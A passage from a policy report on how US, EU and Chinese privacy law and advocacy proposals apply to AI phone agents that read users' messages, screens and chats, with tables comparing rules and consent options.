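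Because the cases settled, no court decided whether an accidental recording is an illegal interception, or whether either company had used recordings to choose ads. The settlements aren't binding precedents, but they show that such claims can last long enough in court to cost a company money. Apple's payment, though, equaled only about nine hours of its 2024 profit.

A claim against a phone agent would also differ from the Siri users' claims, because a person who turns on notification access has agreed to some access, while nobody had asked Siri to listen when it recorded by mistake. The Siri users' cases most resemble the case of the Meta employee whose sister's Signal message reached Muse, since the employee didn't think she had given Muse access to other apps.

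### China after the Doubao phone

When Sacks reviewed China's response in March 2026, the Doubao phone had prompted many proposals but no settled rules for phone agents. Industry contacts told Sacks that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding what to do. No rule prevented other phone makers from giving an agent the same system-level power to operate apps.

| Measure | Status in March 2026 |
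|---|---|
| General data protection law, modeled on the GDPR | Binding, but not written for agents |
| A financial technology alliance's recommendations for agents | Published by industry; not binding |
| Returning control to the user before payments and other risky actions | Proposed, possibly as a mandatory standard |
| Keeping chat logs and photo albums on the phone | Proposed |
| Using antitrust law to stop agents from steering users to the operator's own services | Proposed |

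Researchers at the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, evaluated six smartphones with AI agents and found that the agents could use accessibility permissions to read everything on the screen, including chat logs and bank card passwords, without notifying the user. Some phones turned the permission off after a task, while others left it on after the agent had hailed a ride. Privacy experts told the researchers that users should get a notice and a switch, but the researchers described the actual situation as "rather chaotic".

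Wang Yuan, a Chinese data law scholar, doubts that notices are enough. An agent's operator can't know in advance every purpose it will use data for, and a stream of pop-ups would annoy people without informing them. Wang suggests letting users adjust their consent over time and deleting data automatically.

Keeping chats and photos on the phone would go further, because ByteDance couldn't read data it never received. According to an industry expert cited by Sacks, the Doubao phone instead uploads a screenshot at each step of a complex task, but ByteDance doesn't store the screenshots or train on them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the bank balances that appeared on owners' other devices, unless the balances were synced separately. A rule requiring local processing would make such assurances less important, but it would limit agents to models small enough to run on a phone.

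### Which tests the rules can reach

The table applies the four tests for a flow of data to the main legal rules.

| Rule | Does data leave the user's control? | Can the operator read it? | Is it used beyond the task? | Does the user know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bans on deception | Only if the company misled people about it | Only if the company misled people about it | Mainly if the company promised otherwise | Yes, this is their main concern |
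| US state privacy laws | Partly, through limits on collection | Not directly | Often, though disclosure can widen what is allowed | Yes, through required notices |
| US wiretap laws | Yes, for an interception without the required consent | Relevant to some California judges | Relevant to other California judges | Indirectly, through consent |
| GDPR | Yes, through data minimization | Partly, through duties to design for privacy | Yes, through purpose limitation | Yes, and bystanders too, with exceptions |
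| China's general data protection law | Yes, through data minimization | Not settled for agents | Yes, through purpose limitation | Yes, through consent |

The law is weakest on the second test. None of these rules expressly requires an operator to build a system it can't read, so Meta's plan for a confidential version of Muse remains voluntary.

### Stricter limits or better consent

Fight for the Future, a US digital rights group, wants companies to go well beyond current law. In a March working paper, the group concluded that existing US statutes touch on the risks of agents but don't adequately guard against them (Fight for the Future, 2026). In *AI Snitches*, an open letter to Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two other companies, it asks for a mode that lets any participant ban agents from a private conversation. It also asks that users opt in each app separately, and that developers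 be able to block agents in a way users can't override.

Its most ambitious demand is that an agent get consent from everyone in a chat before sending the chat's contents to a server. This would give Sam a real choice, but it would be hard to meet in large groups. In the family chat of 15, if each of the other 14 members independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all 14 would agree only about 23% of the time (0.9¹⁴). The demand doesn't apply to an agent that reads the chat entirely on the phone, so it would give operators a good reason to develop local models.

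Another request in the letter is that courts be unable to subpoena an agent's data. No company can promise that for data it can read. Either legislators would have to protect the data by law, or the operator would have to design the system so that it has no readable data to hand over.

EPIC campaigns for US law to limit data collection to what people would expect from the service they requested, instead of relying on disclosures. Under such a rule, Meta would have to explain why its phone agent needs access to messages to give a reminder about the weather. The rule would help less when an agent is useful because it finds something unexpected, like Sam's babysitter.

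Operators prefer to let users decide. Meta executives told Axios that requiring approval for every small action can lead people to approve requests reflexively, which makes them less safe. Muse therefore requests approval for more sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk ones if the user has already authorized them. The evidence on prompts supports Meta's point about fatigue, but it also weakens the case for relying on consent, because people often approve requests they have reason to refuse. Consent from the user also doesn't cover Sam, who never sees the request.

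The International Center for Law & Economics argues that regulating how companies use data is more productive in the long run than restricting how they acquire it. It worries that uncertainty about communications law could discourage companies from monitoring agents for security problems. A rule on use could let Meta scan a user's messages for hidden instructions from a hacker but forbid it from training on those messages. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't see how a company uses data on its servers.

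Legislators could combine the two approaches by banning operators from training on messages written by people who haven't agreed to it. Priya's agent could still read Sam's texts to choose a restaurant, because Meta doesn't need to train on them for that task. To check compliance, a regulator would need the same access to training data and server logs as an independent auditor.
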